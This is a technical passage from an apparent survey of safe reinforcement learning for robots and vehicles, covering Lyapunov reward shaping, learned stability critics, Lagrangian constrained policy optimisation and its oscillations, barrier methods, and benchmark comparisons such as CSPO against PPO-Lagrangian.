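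For a machine with inertia, the nearest obstacle may not be the most urgent. Suppose a car has a margin of h = 1 m to a parked van that it is not approaching, and a margin of h = 2 m to a wall that it is approaching at 4 m/s without braking. With α = 0.5, the residual is +0.5 for the van and −3 for the wall. A reward based on the smallest h uses the van's residual and gives no penalty. Penalising the lowest residual instead would give −3, and the penalty would not shrink as more vehicles arrived. However, the reward at each step would then reflect only one obstacle, so a policy that corrects the worst violation would get no credit for reducing the others.

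## How is a stability term added, and when does it change the learned behaviour?

A Lyapunov function V falls as a system approaches its target, so a designer who wants the system to settle can reward each fall in V. Whether this changes the best policy depends on small details of the formula. The best-known version, potential-based shaping, adds the current value of V minus the discounted next value to the reward. This leaves the best policy unchanged, however large the added term is. Leaving out the discount factor can change the best policy, and so can a penalty on rises in V. Other methods learn V during training and use it to correct the policy directly.

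### Potential-based shaping

Rewarding progress can go wrong if moving back is not penalised. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a bicycle-riding agent for driving towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

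Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this problem. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. For a stability term Φ = −V, so F = V(s) − γV(s′). A fall in V earns a bonus, and a large enough rise costs points. Over N steps, the discounted terms add up to

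[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᴺΦ(s_N) − γᴺ⁻¹Φ(s_{N−1})].

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). On an infinite trajectory, γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks to zero, so the total is −Φ(s₀), which equals V(s₀).

This last step requires γ below 1. It also requires a bounded Φ, as Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. The bound matters here because a squared distance has no upper limit. If a system diverges so fast that V grows by more than a factor of 1/γ per step, γᴺΦ(s_N) does not vanish.

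Since V(s₀) depends only on where the system starts, the shaping term raises every policy's return from that state by the same amount. Klassen's slides show that shaping similarly changes the value of a single action from Q(s, a) to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). The values of all actions in a state shift equally, so the best action stays the best. The same shift applies to any policy, so a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal.

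This is a limitation for safety. In the earlier example, the robot starts at (4, 0), its charging dock is at (0, 0), and a pillar stands at (2, 0). Suppose the robot loses one point per step until it docks and the reward ignores the pillar. The best route is then the straight line through the pillar. With V as the squared distance to the dock, shaping adds exactly 16 points to every route that reaches the dock, whether it goes through the pillar or around it, so the straight line is still the best route. Multiplying V by a thousand would add 16,000 points to each of these routes and leave the best one unchanged. Using a barrier function as the potential would not change the best route either.

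Shaping can still change how fast the policy learns. The robot gets feedback on its first step instead of only after it reaches the dock. According to Klassen, the ideal potential is the optimal value function, because every state then has an optimal shaped value of zero and little is left to learn. A Lyapunov function therefore helps most when −V resembles the true value of each state. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily by steering exploration away from useful states. Training always stops after finitely many steps, so shaping may improve or worsen the deployed policy even though it doesn't change the optimal one.

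### Where the episode ends

Most training programs cut trajectories short, and γᴺΦ(s_N) then stays in the total. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that this can change which choice is best. In his example, an agent can end the episode in one state with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, or in another with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. With shaping and a starting potential of zero, the first option is worth 100 + 10γ and the second is worth 1,000γ, so the agent does better by choosing the state with no reward whenever γ exceeds about 0.1.

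Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero in whatever state the episode ends, even if a time limit ended it. Intuitively, each transition subtracts the potential that the previous one added, but nothing subtracts the potential added by the final transition (*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

The remedy produces an odd-looking reward when used with a Lyapunov function. Suppose the episode ends when the robot hits the near edge of the pillar at (2.5, 0), where V is 6.25. The last step starts from a state with V slightly above 6.25 and ends with a potential of zero, so the robot receives a bonus of more than 6 points for crashing. This bonus only brings the crashed trajectory's total up to the same 16 points as every other trajectory. If the designer leaves the potential at −6.25 instead, the crashed trajectory's total is 6.25γᴺ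 points lower than under correct shaping. That might well reduce collisions, but it would do so through an ordinary penalty on the final state, whose size would depend on the distance to the dock and not on the severity of the crash.

### Penalising a rise in V

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, which Bahrpeyma states with its qualifications. Apart from rescaling the reward or adding a constant, the potential-based form is the only extra reward on transitions that keeps the best policy in every environment. A designer who wants the stability term to change the best policy therefore has to break the form. The usual way is a one-sided penalty,

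−w · max(0, V(s′) − (1 − λ)V(s)),

which is zero when V shrinks by at least a fraction λ in one step. Like the one-sided barrier residual, it gives no bonus for doing more than required.

The stability term can change the best policy for the worse. Suppose a wall runs from (2, −3) to (2, 3) and the robot is against it at (2, 0). V is 4 there and 13 at either end of the wall, so any route round it raises V by at least 9. With λ = 0 and w = 1, the detour incurs a penalty of at least 9, ignoring discounting. If the reward for docking is 5, the best policy is to stay behind the wall forever. Potential-based shaping would leave the detour as attractive as before, because the robot recovers the loss as V falls on the way to the dock. A positive λ helps by penalising standing still by λV per step, but the underlying problem is the choice of V. If V instead measured distance along the shortest clear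 path to the dock, it would fall all the way round the wall.

Olkin, Compton and Ames (2026), in *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the optimum is stable when V is well chosen. They minimise a discounted sum of the cost

ℓ = βV(s) + ρ · max(0, V(s′) − (1 − λ)V(s)),

and assume that some controller can always shrink V by the fraction λ or more. The squared distance fails this assumption at the wall. The proof is short:

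- The assumed controller never incurs the one-sided penalty, and V shrinks geometrically under it. Its total cost from s is at most βV(s)/(1 − γ(1 − λ)).
- The optimal cost J*(s) cannot be higher than that, so βV(s) is at least (1 − γ(1 − λ))J*(s).
- Under the optimal policy J*(s) = ℓ + γJ*(s′), and ℓ is at least βV(s). Substituting gives J*(s′) ≤ (1 − λ)J*(s).

The optimal cost therefore shrinks by a fixed fraction at every step and is a Lyapunov function. If V has suitable quadratic bounds, the system converges exponentially to the target from nearby states. V itself may rise temporarily.

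The proof uses only one fact about the one-sided penalty, that the assumed controller avoids it, and would still hold with ρ = 0. The theorem therefore gives a good reason to penalise V itself but does not show how much the penalty on rises adds. It also concerns the exact optimum. Olkin and colleagues checked their bounds on a cart-pole and a simpler system by solving for the optimal controller numerically, without reinforcement learning.

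The practical case for the penalty comes from robotics. In *CLF-RL*, Li, Olkin and colleagues (2025) trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to follow precomputed walking motions. They observe that an ordinary tracking reward gives two states with the same error the same score, even if one is converging on the reference motion and the other is drifting away. Their V combines position and velocity errors. One reward term is largest when V is small, and another depends on whether V is falling fast enough, which they estimate from successive states. They tried two versions of the second term. The clipped, one-sided version needed careful scaling, and the smooth version, which also rewards unnecessarily fast convergence, could dominate the total reward.

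The resulting policies were more robust than a baseline policy and performed better than policies trained with a classic tracking reward, both in simulation and on the real robot. However, Li and colleagues built V for a simplified model in which the controller sets the acceleration of each tracked quantity directly, whereas a real humanoid has limited motors and feet that strike the ground. Nobody has shown that this V satisfies the theorem's assumption for the full robot, so the evidence that the reward works well comes from the walking results rather than the proof.

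### A Lyapunov function as a substitute for foresight

An earlier method changes the optimum by dropping a single γ. Westenbroek, Castañeda and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Design for Robust and Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, add V(s′) − V(s) to the cost at each step, where potential-based shaping would add γV(s′) − V(s). The discounted sum no longer cancels completely:

Σ γᵏ[V(s_{k+1}) − V(s_k)] = −V(s₀) + (1 − γ) Σ γᵏV(s_{k+1}).

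The first part is the usual constant. The second penalises the policy by (1 − γ)V for every later state, so the term does not change the best policy at γ = 1 and has its full effect at γ = 0, when the policy is optimised only one step ahead.

They wanted small discount factors because such problems need less data. But stability is a long-run property, and a short-sighted policy may not find it worth paying for. Take a system with one state, x′ = 2x + u, which doubles its error at every step unless the input u counteracts it. The ordinary cost is x² + u². Adding the change in V = 5x² gives these optimal policies:

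| γ | Next state, ordinary cost | Next state, with the Lyapunov term |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00x | 0.33x |
| 0.2 | 1.38x | 0.34x |
| 0.5 | 0.72x | 0.35x |
| 1 | 0.38x | 0.38x |

With the ordinary cost, the optimal policy stabilises the system only if γ is above one third. With γ = 0 it applies no input, because any input raises the immediate cost and helps only later. The Lyapunov term includes that later benefit in the immediate cost, so the system settles at every discount factor. At γ = 1 the two columns agree, as the formula predicts.

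Westenbroek and colleagues also prove that the term can make stability less sensitive to imperfect training. In the example with γ = 0, the best input is −1.67x, and their condition guarantees stability for any rule that keeps the input between about −2.2x and −1.1x. A policy's input can therefore differ from the best one by nearly a third and still stabilise the system. But applying the theorem requires a bound on the policy's shortfall at every state, which training does not supply.

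They used γ = 0 to improve an existing controller on a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot. After five minutes of real-world data, the robot tracked commanded speeds much better. With an unmodelled load equal to a third of the robot's mass, one minute of data cut the tracking error to about a third. In simulation, their method needed about 2,000 steps to reach a tracking error that a standard cost function first reached after about 24,000.

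The experiment on a real cart-pole, in which a cart has to swing a pole upright and balance it, had no hand-made Lyapunov function. It used the value function learned while training a policy in simulation with γ = 0.999 as V. After one ten-second trial on the hardware, the corrected policy completed the swing-up, and after a second trial it recovered from several pushes.

The method relies on a reasonable first guess at V. In another simulation, Westenbroek and colleagues limited a pendulum's motor until it could no longer push the pendulum straight up, though their V assumed it could. The method still worked, but it needed a larger discount factor to give later outcomes enough weight for the policy to learn to swing back first. They concede that it is not yet clear when a rough guess is good enough.

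### Learning the Lyapunov function

If nobody can write down a suitable V, a neural network can represent it. Chang and Gao (2021), in *Stabilizing Neural Control Using Self-Learned Almost Lyapunov Critics*, train such a network alongside the policy. They score it with the empirical Lyapunov risk, which is an average over N sampled states plus one term for the target:

(1/N) Σ [max(0, −V(sᵢ)) + max(0, V̇(sᵢ))] + V(0)².

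The first term penalises negative values of V, the second penalises states where V is rising, and the last pulls V towards zero at the target, which here is the origin. Computing the rate of change V̇ exactly would require a model of the dynamics. Chang and Gao estimate it from two consecutive states instead, as

V̇(s) ≈ [V(s′) − V(s)]/Δt.

The risk does not include the task reward, so the designer can reward speed or comfort without having to make the reward measure stability.

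A true Lyapunov function has zero risk, but so does a network that outputs zero everywhere. That network's output is never negative, never rises and is zero at the target, yet it contains no information about stability. A low risk is therefore not enough to show stability, even if the samples missed no states.

The network then corrects the policy through the advantage estimate for each action. The algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. Chang and Gao replace its usual advantage A with

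(1 − β)A + β · min(0, −V̇).

Suppose an action has an advantage of +2 but raises V from 4.0 to 4.2 in 0.05 seconds, so that V̇ = 4. With β = 0.5, the corrected advantage is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 4 = −1, and the update makes the action less likely. If V had fallen, the second term would have been zero. The correction applies only to the current step, whereas the critic propagates a penalty in the reward back to earlier states. V therefore has to contain all the information about later consequences.

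In simulation, Chang and Gao's method learned to fly a quadrotor along a path, while an earlier Lyapunov-based algorithm by Han and colleagues failed to learn a working controller. In a car-steering task, all the algorithms followed the training path well. Chang and Gao's policy also generalised well to a path not used in training, which they attribute to the shape of its learned V.

Chang and Gao acknowledge that samples alone cannot show that the network is a true Lyapunov function, so they use a 2020 theorem by Liu, Liberzon and Zharnitsky on "almost Lyapunov" functions, which allows small patches where V does not fall fast enough. If every patch is small enough and V rises slowly enough within it, the system stays in the surrounding region and ends up close to the target, though not necessarily at it. Chang and Gao evaluated V̇ on a grid of pendulum states and found a region where the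 remaining violations were few and scattered. How fine the grid must be depends on how quickly V̇ can change between its points, which is hard to know without a model.

A failed check does not show that a policy is unstable, because the candidate V may be a poor choice. In the same experiment, the learned V passed the conditions for the pendulum policy, but a simple quadratic V taken from a linear model failed them.

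### Reusing old data

Chang and Gao's method is on-policy, meaning that it learns V from data gathered by the current policy. This takes a lot of data, but the method does it because whether V falls depends on what the policy does, so data from an old policy can be misleading.

Gill and Constantinescu (2025), in *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning*, get round this by letting the learned function depend on the action as well. They write it L(s, a) and estimate its rate of change from a stored transition as

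[L(s′, π(s′)) − L(s, a)]/Δt,

where π(s′) is the action the current policy would take in the next state. The stored data supply the action taken and its result, and the current policy supplies the next action. The critic's Q(s, a) makes use of old data in the same way.

Gill and Constantinescu also require L to fall at a minimum rate μ, so the second term of the risk becomes the positive part of the sum of L's rate of change and μ. This excludes the all-zero function, which now incurs a penalty of μ at every sample. However, the risk can no longer reach zero at the target, because L cannot fall further there. They therefore include μ in training but omit it when checking the conditions.

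The policy update changes in two ways, depending on the algorithm:

- In soft actor-critic (SAC), which can learn from old data, they add β times the same positive part to the policy's loss. The usual terms, which favour high Q-values and some randomness, stay as they were.
- In PPO, they subtract β times the positive part from the advantage. Unlike Chang and Gao, they do not scale down the original advantage.

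They tested the SAC version on a simulated pendulum whose motor is too weak to lift it directly from some positions. Over ten random seeds and 100,000 training steps, this version reached the highest reward of the five algorithms compared, and did so in the fewest steps. In the sample trajectory they plot, it held the pendulum closest to upright. Chang and Gao's method came close but with more jitter, and ordinary SAC held the pendulum steady but further from upright. Along the simulated trajectories, the new L violated the decrease condition least often.

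They used the PPO version, again with ten seeds, to train a simulated quadrotor to follow a path. It reached about the same reward as Chang and Gao's method, but sooner, and ordinary PPO finished with a slightly lower reward. The PPO version learned from fresh data, so this result supports the new form of the Lyapunov term but does not test the reuse of old data.

Gill and Constantinescu tuned β and μ by hand, ran no hardware tests and did not measure how much bias the old data introduce. They call the Lyapunov function a "stability certificate" in the abstract, but list the lack of stability guarantees among the limitations. The stated limitation is more accurate, because a risk of zero on a batch of data shows only that the conditions held for those transitions. A proof for a whole region also has to cover the states between them.

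### High return without stability

In the one-state example, the optimal policy at γ = 0.2 multiplies the error by 1.38 at every step, so the system is unstable. Further training would not help, because the policy already maximises the objective. A high return is evidence of stability only if the objective penalises instability heavily enough over a long enough horizon.

Policies that earn a high return and settle the system may still get there in different ways. Chang and Gao found that ordinary PPO and SAC policies often let the pendulum fall and swing all the way round before it came to rest upright, whereas the policy trained with a Lyapunov term brought it up without falling. In two simulated walking tasks, every algorithm could earn a high reward, but the gaits differed, and the Lyapunov-trained policy kept a better posture.

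Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) add in *Dissimilarity-Based Markov Decision Processes for Stabilizing State Distributions* that a system with random disturbances can keep oscillating even when its average cost is constant. For instance, a vehicle that should stay in the middle of its lane might swing forever between 10 cm left and 10 cm right. If the cost is the distance from the centre line, it is the same at every step as for a vehicle that stays 10 cm to one side. Shen and colleagues derive conditions under which a learned policy remains stable despite learning and estimation errors, and they check these conditions on a simple linear system. For HalfCheetah, a standard simulated running robot, their policies came closer to the desired spread of speeds, but they did not establish the stability conditions for those policies. According to Kushwaha and Biron, the main open problem for Lyapunov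 methods in reinforcement learning is whether a certificate stays valid when neural networks only approximate the functions in it and when the system meets states unlike those in training.

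## How can safety terms enter the policy update as constraints?

A safety weight in the reward has no physical meaning, so a designer can't tell in advance whether 0.5 or 5 will make collisions rare enough. A constrained Markov decision process lets the designer set a limit instead, such as an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode, and the weight is then adjusted during training. A separate critic estimates the safety cost, which is kept out of the reward, and the training program uses that estimate when it updates the policy.

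### The Lagrangian and its updates

Let J_R be the expected return, J_C the expected accumulated cost and d the limit. The problem is to maximise J_R subject to J_C ≤ d. The Lagrangian combines both into one expression:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

Here λ is the multiplier, not the Lyapunov decay rate that had the same letter earlier. Training looks for a policy that makes L as large as possible and a multiplier that makes it as small as possible. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price of violating the constraint. In PPO-Lagrangian, the version built on PPO, each round has four steps:

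1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record rewards and costs.
2. Update both critics, and estimate a reward advantage A_R and a cost advantage A_C for every action.
3. Update the policy using A_R − λA_C, with λ fixed.
4. Replace λ with max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)), where J_C is the average cost in the batch and η is a step size.

Suppose an action has a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 3. Its combined advantage is 2 − 3λ, so the policy update makes the action more likely at λ = 0.5, where the combined advantage is +0.5, and less likely at λ = 1, where it is −1.

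Algorithms that learn from stored data use Q − λQ_c in the same way, where Q_c is the cost critic. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) note in *SafeRL-Kit* that the policy has to change faster than the multiplier λ, and use step sizes of 0.0003 for the policy and 0.00001 for λ.

### Why the multiplier lags and oscillates

The multiplier adds up past violations, a method control engineers call integral control. It rises for as long as the cost is above the limit, so it peaks a quarter-cycle after the cost does, when the cost returns to the limit. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) identifies this delay as the source of the oscillations.

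A small example shows the size of the effect. Suppose the best return available at expected cost c is 2c − c²/50. Without a constraint the best cost is 50. With a limit of 25, the correct multiplier is 1, the slope of the return at that point. Let the policy follow the gradient of the Lagrangian, and let λ rise at 0.01 times the violation. Starting from the unconstrained optimum, training goes as follows:

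| Training time | Expected cost | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 18 | 25 | 2.7 |
| 32 | 12 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 0.1 |
| 64 | 32 | 0.7 |

When the cost first reaches the limit, the multiplier λ is nearly three times too high, so the policy becomes more cautious until its cost is less than half the limit. By then λ is falling, and it falls so far that the cost rises above the limit again.

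Stooke and colleagues build on a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr, which shows that the policy parameters x obey the equation of a damped oscillator:

ẍ + Aẋ + αg∇g = 0.

Here g is J_C − d, α is the multiplier's learning rate, and the damping A comes from the curvature of the return and the cost. If both are nearly linear, there is almost no damping. Lowering α doesn't solve the problem, because the policy may then violate the limit for many updates before the penalty takes full effect.

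Their remedy adds two terms to the multiplier, one proportional to the current violation and one that responds when the cost is rising. In the example, a proportional term of 0.16 times the violation stops the cost from falling below about 24. In a simulated task with a four-legged robot, the full method damped the oscillations and greatly reduced violations. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) goes further by estimating the disturbances that drive the cost and compensating for them. The classic and proportional updates are formally special cases of its rule.

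*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) addresses another difficulty. Even with a perfect cost estimate, the multiplier that minimises the Lagrangian for a fixed policy jumps from zero to its largest allowed value when the cost exceeds the limit. The paper replaces this jump with a smooth response to the sum of the average cost and a second average weighted towards high-return trajectories. The penalty starts when this sum exceeds the limit. If high-return trajectories have about the same cost as others, it therefore starts when the average cost is about half the limit.

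On HASARD, a set of tasks with first-person camera images, the method beat the human baseline's mean reward in six of eighteen settings while staying within the cost limits. Its convergence proof covers policies stored as tables, not neural networks. Even for tables, training may converge to a policy that exceeds the limit by a bounded amount.

### Barrier and Lyapunov conditions at sampled states

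The limit d applies to an average over whole episodes, whereas a barrier condition applies at every state. Let b(s, a) be the barrier residual, which must not be negative. With N recorded states, the policy loss becomes

(1/N) Σ [−Q(sᵢ, π(sᵢ)) + λ · max(0, −b(sᵢ, π(sᵢ)))].

In the earlier example of the car 6 m from the wall, where the residual is −3 − 2a, each additional 1 m/s² of braking lowers the penalty by 2λ until the car meets the barrier condition. The gradient therefore pushes the policy towards braking even before a critic has learned that coasting leads to a crash. A Lyapunov condition works the same way. Its violation is the positive part of V(s′) − (1 − c)V(s), where c is the required fractional decrease in V.

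Calculating this gradient requires knowing how the residual depends on the action. This can come from a model or from a learned function of state and action, such as the L(s, a) that Gill and Constantinescu train. Without either, the designer can record max(0, −b) as a cost at each step and use the cost advantage in PPO-Lagrangian.

A single λ applies the same penalty weight in every state. *SafeRL-Kit* also includes Feasible Actor-Critic, by Ma and colleagues, in which a second network outputs a multiplier for each state, so the weight can be high near an obstacle and zero on an open road. But according to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such a network makes the oscillations worse. It can generalise a high multiplier from a hazard to safe states nearby. When the policy changes and visits other states, the network can also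 lose the multipliers it learned for states that are still dangerous. The paper adds a quadratic penalty that stabilises the multipliers.

A cost critic can replace the barrier when nobody can write one down. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, require Q_c(s, a) ≤ 0.1 at every visited state, with a cost of 1 for each unsafe step. In a deterministic system with γ = 0.99, an accurate critic below this limit rules out any unsafe step for more than 200 steps, because an unsafe step 200 steps ahead would add 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13 to Q_c. In a random system, the same limit permits nearly a 10% chance that the next step is unsafe. Zhang and colleagues observe that losses of this kind rarely produce a policy with zero cost, so they also correct the action at run time.

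### Adaptive multiplier, logarithmic barrier or exact penalty

There are two common alternatives to adapting λ. Interior-point policy optimisation (IPO), which Liu, Ding and Liu introduced in 2020, adds a logarithm of the remaining slack to the objective:

J_R + (1/t) ln(d − J_C).

The logarithm goes to minus infinity as the cost approaches the limit, and the constant t controls how close the best policy gets. An exact penalty is zero up to the limit and then grows in proportion to the excess:

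J_R − κ max(0, J_C − d).

In the earlier example, where the limit is 25 and the correct multiplier is 1, the optima are:

| Method | Setting | Expected cost of the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive multiplier | after convergence | 25 |
| Logarithmic barrier | t = 0.1 | 17.3 |
| Logarithmic barrier | t = 1 | 24.0 |
| Logarithmic barrier | t = 10 | 24.9 |
| Exact penalty | κ = 0.5 | 37.5 |
| Exact penalty | κ = 2 or κ = 20 | 25 |

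The logarithmic barrier always reduces return somewhat. A larger barrier parameter t makes this loss of return smaller but the gradient steeper near the limit. The barrier also requires a starting policy that already meets the limit, since the logarithm is undefined above it. The exact penalty works with any starting policy and reaches the constrained optimum with a finite penalty coefficient κ.

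Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove this last property. Their theorem states that if κ is at least as large as the greatest multiplier at the constrained optimum, the penalised and constrained problems have the same optimal solutions. For one constraint, write G for J_C − d, π* for the constrained optimum and λ* for its multiplier. Then for every policy,

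J_R − κ max(0, G) ≤ J_R − λ* max(0, G) ≤ J_R − λ*G ≤ J_R(π*).

The first step uses κ ≥ λ*, and the second holds because max(0, G) ≥ G. The third assumes that π* maximises the Lagrangian at λ*. Since π* meets the limit, its penalty is zero, so no policy can score higher on the penalised objective.

The third step is the hardest to justify. It is reasonable when optimizing over all possible policies, because constrained Markov decision processes have no duality gap as long as some policy meets the limit with some margin. But a neural network can represent only some policies, and the optimality conditions that Zhang, Shen and colleagues cite establish only a stationary point of the Lagrangian, which may not be its maximum.

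When κ = λ*, the penalised problem can have extra solutions that break the limit. For example, if the return equals the cost c and the limit is 25, then λ* = 1. With κ = 1, every cost above 25 gives the same penalised return as 25, so those costs are also optimal. A κ strictly above λ* excludes them.

In practice nobody knows λ*, and choosing a very large κ is risky because P3O evaluates each new policy on states that the old policy visited. The worst-case error from this shortcut grows in proportion to κ and the number of constraints, and with the square root of the distance between the two policies. P3O therefore either raises κ gradually or rescales the advantages so that one moderate κ suits many tasks.

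In a simulated task where a four-legged robot runs in a circle, with a cost limit of 50, P3O reached a return of 254 at a cost of 46. PPO-Lagrangian stayed further below the limit, with a return of 190 at a cost of 28. In a task where the agent gathers apples among bombs, P3O had the highest return, but its average cost of 0.51 was slightly above the limit of 0.5. The theorem concerns a limit on expected cost. The next section covers the separate question of penalties for reaching failure states.

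### Two different things called a barrier

IPO's logarithmic barrier and a control barrier function constrain different things. IPO's barrier keeps the expected cost of the policy as a whole below the limit d. A control barrier function imposes a condition at each state that makes the safe set forward invariant.

If a car crashes in one episode out of a hundred and each crash has a cost of 1, the average cost is 0.01 per episode. With a limit of 0.02, the policy is well inside IPO's barrier, even though h falls below zero in every crash.

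### One critic for safety and stability

*Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robot Control using Control Lyapunov Barrier Functions* (Du, Han and colleagues, 2023) uses a single function V for both stability and safety. V is a Lyapunov function for the goal that is also below a threshold ĉ in safe states and at or above ĉ in unsafe ones, including states from which the policy will inevitably fail. If V falls at every step, a trajectory that starts below ĉ can never reach an unsafe state.

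They combined the Lyapunov and barrier functions because a quadrotor with separate ones often got stuck in front of a wall, where the pull of the goal balanced the push of the obstacle. Training with two separate critics also failed to converge.

Their method turns the ordinary critic into the combined function. The cost at each step is the distance to the goal, and an unsafe state has a large fixed cost. An accurate critic nearly meets the decrease condition already: at their γ = 0.999, its value falls whenever the current distance is more than a thousandth of the next value. They strengthen this tendency with a multiplier in the critic's loss:

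½[Q(s, a) − Q_target]² + λ[Q(s′, π(s′)) − Q(s, a) + k].

The critic's loss has two parts. The first is the usual prediction error. The second applies to states outside both the goal and the unsafe set, and sets a target for the critic's value to fall by at least k per step on average. The multiplier on the second part rises when the sampled data miss this target. The policy then chooses actions with low Q, so the condition affects the policy through the critic.

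The average is weaker than the definition, because a large fall in one state can offset a rise in another. Du and colleagues prove that their averaged condition is enough for safety and for reaching the goal, but they also assume that V already identifies exactly the states from which the policy stays safe, and checking that assumption is most of the work of certifying the policy.

They tested the method on a Crazyflie, a small quadrotor, flying in a vertical plane among obstacles. Over five random seeds, the method caused fewer violations during training than three other safe learning algorithms, and its trained policy also did better than theirs in real flights. The boundary V = ĉ moved closer to the true edges of the obstacles as training went on, but the learned function still classed some unsafe corners as safe, so it was not a certificate.

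### A comparison from 2026

Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, tackle the lag by adding an immediate penalty to the multiplier. When the cost exceeds the limit by g, the policy update uses

λ + k·g/‖∇g‖²

in place of λ, where k sets the strength and ∇g is the gradient of the cost with respect to the policy's parameters. If a small change in the policy would change the cost a lot, the correction is gentle, which prevents overshooting. If the cost barely responds, the correction is stronger. Within the limit the extra term vanishes, so it doesn't move the constrained optimum.

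CSPO was tested against eleven other algorithms on nine simulated tasks. In the five locomotion tasks, a robot earns reward for moving forward and incurs costs for going too fast. In the four navigation tasks, a point robot or a car must reach goals or buttons while avoiding hazards. Every task had a cost limit of 25, and each algorithm trained for 10 million steps with five seeds. The table gives the return near the end of training, with the cost in brackets. EPO penalises costs above the limit with a mix of linear and squared terms.

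| Task | CSPO | PPO-Lagrangian | IPO | EPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,232 (24.5) | 3,134 (24.3) | 3,124 (26.6) | 2,755 (13.9) |
| Humanoid | 6,497 (18.0) | 6,415 (25.5) | 6,270 (30.4) | 5,746 (13.1) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,008 (15.5) | 1,841 (24.6) | 1,826 (23.8) | 2,102 (10.9) |
| Hopper | 1,692 (7.1) | 607 (22.6) | 186 (27.1) | 1,340 (12.1) |
| Swimmer | 91 (4.8) | 64 (30.5) | 45 (25.6) | 42 (19.2) |
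| CarButton | 0.70 (23.4) | 0.52 (25.8) | 1.13 (34.7) | 0.14 (24.2) |
| CarGoal | 27.1 (24.0) | 27.7 (26.8) | 27.4 (27.1) | 25.1 (25.2) |
| PointButton | 10.2 (24.4) | 9.1 (24.1) | 7.9 (28.6) | 6.4 (24.3) |
| PointGoal | 23.8 (23.7) | 21.8 (22.0) | 23.4 (27.5) | 20.2 (24.6) |

CSPO's average cost was within the limit in all nine tasks. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded it in four, and IPO in eight, even though IPO's ideal barrier is infinite at the limit. Noisy cost estimates and finite update steps probably pushed IPO's policies over the limit. Damping the multiplier did not always work either. The method of Stooke and colleagues, which does this, scored only 6.4 on PointGoal, with a cost of 25.1.

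CSPO's advantage in return is less clear. On HalfCheetah, the FOCOPS algorithm reached a return of 2,871 with a cost of 20.3, well ahead of CSPO's return. The confidence intervals overlap on several other tasks. Belouadah and colleagues also chose different values of k for locomotion and navigation.

CSPO brought the cost back under the limit faster than PPO-Lagrangian on every task. It took 3.1 rounds of training instead of 7.1 on PointGoal, and 5.2 instead of 14.0 on Ant. APPO, which adds a quadratic penalty without the gradient scaling, took 4.1 rounds on PointGoal and 4.6 on Ant, so much of the improvement may come from having any immediate penalty. Faster recovery did not always mean fewer violations, since CSPO and PPO-Lagrangian each had about 122 on Ant.

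### What a satisfied limit still allows

A policy that meets an expected-cost limit can still have serious accidents. Suppose each collision has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.1 per episode. A robot that brushes against an obstacle at 0.5 m/s in one episode out of five has an expected cost of 0.2, which exceeds the limit. If the same robot instead hits a wall at 10 m/s in one episode out of twenty, its expected cost is 0.05, which is within the limit, although each collision involves 400 times as much kinetic energy.

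Making the cost proportional to the energy would reverse the order, but very rare crashes would remain a problem because training has to estimate the average cost from samples. If a crash costs 1,000 and happens in one episode out of 10,000, the expected cost is 0.1, twice a limit of 0.05. A run of 10 million steps contains 10,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each. If the crash rate stays the same, the run has a 37% chance of containing no crashes. The measured cost is then zero in every batch, and the multiplier never rises.

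## Does a large enough penalty make the best policy safe?

A limit on expected cost still allows some failures. A designer who wants none can instead subtract a large fixed penalty p from the reward whenever the system reaches the failure set. Massiani and colleagues proved that this works if the dynamics are deterministic and a system that can no longer avoid failure always fails within a fixed time. Under these conditions, there is a finite threshold p\*, and for every penalty above it, all optimal policies are safe from every state in the viability kernel. These policies are also the best for the original task among those that never fail.

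The theorem applies only to exactly optimal policies. It fails or weakens when the designer allows some risk, the dynamics are random, or the training algorithm rewards randomness.

### The proof

Call the states outside the viability kernel doomed, and let T be the largest number of steps a doomed system can last before it fails. The proof compares two ways of acting at the edge of the kernel:

- A policy that starts in the kernel and later fails must at some point take a step out of it. Build a second policy that copies the first until just before that step and then stays in the kernel. The two collect the same rewards up to that point.
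- Leaving earns at most R_out for the step itself, plus γ times the value of a doomed state. That value is at most R_doom(1 + γ + … + γᵀ) − γᵀp, because the penalty arrives within T steps whatever the policy does. It falls without limit as p grows.
- Staying earns at least R_in + γJ_min, where J_min is the best safe return from the worst state in the kernel. The penalty does not appear here, since a safe policy never pays it.

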